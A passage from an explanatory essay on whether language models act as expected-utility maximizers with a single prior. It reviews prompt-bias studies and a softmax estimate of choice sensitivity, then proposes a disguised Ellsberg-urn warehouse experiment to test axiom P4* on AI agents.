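Asking the models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points, and asking them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about 4 points. When Bini and colleagues added a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings about human biases to the rational-investor prompt, the share of rational answers to questions related to those findings fell by about 29 points. So information about a bias may lead a model to reproduce it instead of avoiding it. Ellsberg's urn puzzle is famous and probably appears many times in training data, so a model that picks the known urn may be repeating descriptions of how people choose.

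Another approach is to assume that a model has one prior and estimate it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, supposes that an agent chooses option f with probability

exp(s × SEU(f)) / (the sum of exp(s × SEU(g)) over all the options g).

If s is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as s grows it comes closer to always maximizing expected utility. If two options differ in expected utility by 0.1, the agent picks the better one about 73 percent of the time when s = 10 and more than 99 percent of the time when s = 50.

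In simulations, Helzner could estimate s well but learned little about the agent's beliefs and utilities. An agent may like a bet because it expects to win or because it values the prize highly, and a realistic number of choices barely distinguishes these explanations, even though the model assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Adding choices with known odds, which should help reveal the utilities, narrowed the estimates by less than 1 percent.

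Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a detectable effect on s in two of the four combinations of model and task. The study did not test for ambiguity aversion, because the formula assumes a single prior. To find out whether a model has a single prior, it seems better to look for choices that no prior allows than to estimate the prior.

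### How to test P4* on an AI agent

None of these studies of language models tests P4*, which requires that the event on which an agent wants the better prize not depend on what the prizes are or on what happens elsewhere. The studies also used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026.

A better experiment would disguise Ellsberg's urn so that a model couldn't repeat a well-known answer. Suppose an AI agent works for a warehouse with 120 sealed crates. Supplier A sent 40 of them, and suppliers B and C sent the other 80 in an unknown proportion. A worker will open one crate at random, and the agent makes two choices for the warehouse.

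| Choice | Bet with known odds | Bet with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 if the crate is from A | $101 if it is from B |
| 2 | $100 if the crate is from B or C | $101 if it is from A or C |

The extra dollar prevents ties. An agent with a single prior must think A more likely than B if it takes the known odds in choice 1, and B more likely than A if it takes them in choice 2.

- Taking the known odds both times counts against P4*.
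- Taking them once is consistent with P4* and reveals which of A and B the agent thinks is more likely.
- Taking the unknown odds both times is also consistent, and is what an agent should do if it thinks A and B equally likely. It would count against P4* only if the agent still did so after the extra dollar moved to the known odds.

The experimenter should put each choice in a separate conversation, because an agent that sees both may evaluate them together, as in Raiffa's argument about the coin. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li, in which paying people for one randomly selected choice roughly halved their measured ambiguity aversion.

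A model may answer as though it had different priors in separate conversations. But no single prior allows an agent to take the known odds in both choice 1 and choice 2, so in any mixture of agents with single priors, the shares taking the known odds in the two choices can add up to at most 100 percent. If the shares were 90 and 80 percent, at least 70 percent of the agents in any mixture that produced them would have to violate P4*.

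Some of those violations might be errors. To measure the error rate, the experimenter can offer both choices again after telling the agent that each supplier sent exactly 40 crates. The $101 bet is then better both times, so an agent that still takes $100 has made a mistake unrelated to ambiguity.

An agent might also suspect that someone arranged the crates to make it lose. To address this, the experimenter could tell it that the crates were sealed before anyone designed the bets, and let it pick B or C. If A has a probability of 1/3, at least one of B and C must have a probability of 1/3 or more. An agent with a single prior should therefore prefer $101 on one of them to $100 on A, even if it suspects that the other supplier sent very few crates.

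P4* also covers acts with more than two outcomes, so further rounds should include middle prizes, such as $50 if the crate is from C. The whole test should use several prompts, some telling the agent to maximize profit and others giving no goal. If the pattern reversed from one prompt to another, the results would reflect the prompts more than any stable preference of the agent.

The agent could also divide 50 budgets among three securities, as the human subjects did. If the prices were further apart than in the example above, each violation of a single prior would cost the agent more. If the agent scored high for the multiple-prior class and low for probabilistic sophistication, as the subject who balanced A and B did, that would be good evidence that it doesn't act on one prior. The difference between the two scores would measure how far it departs from a single prior, as a share of its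 budget.
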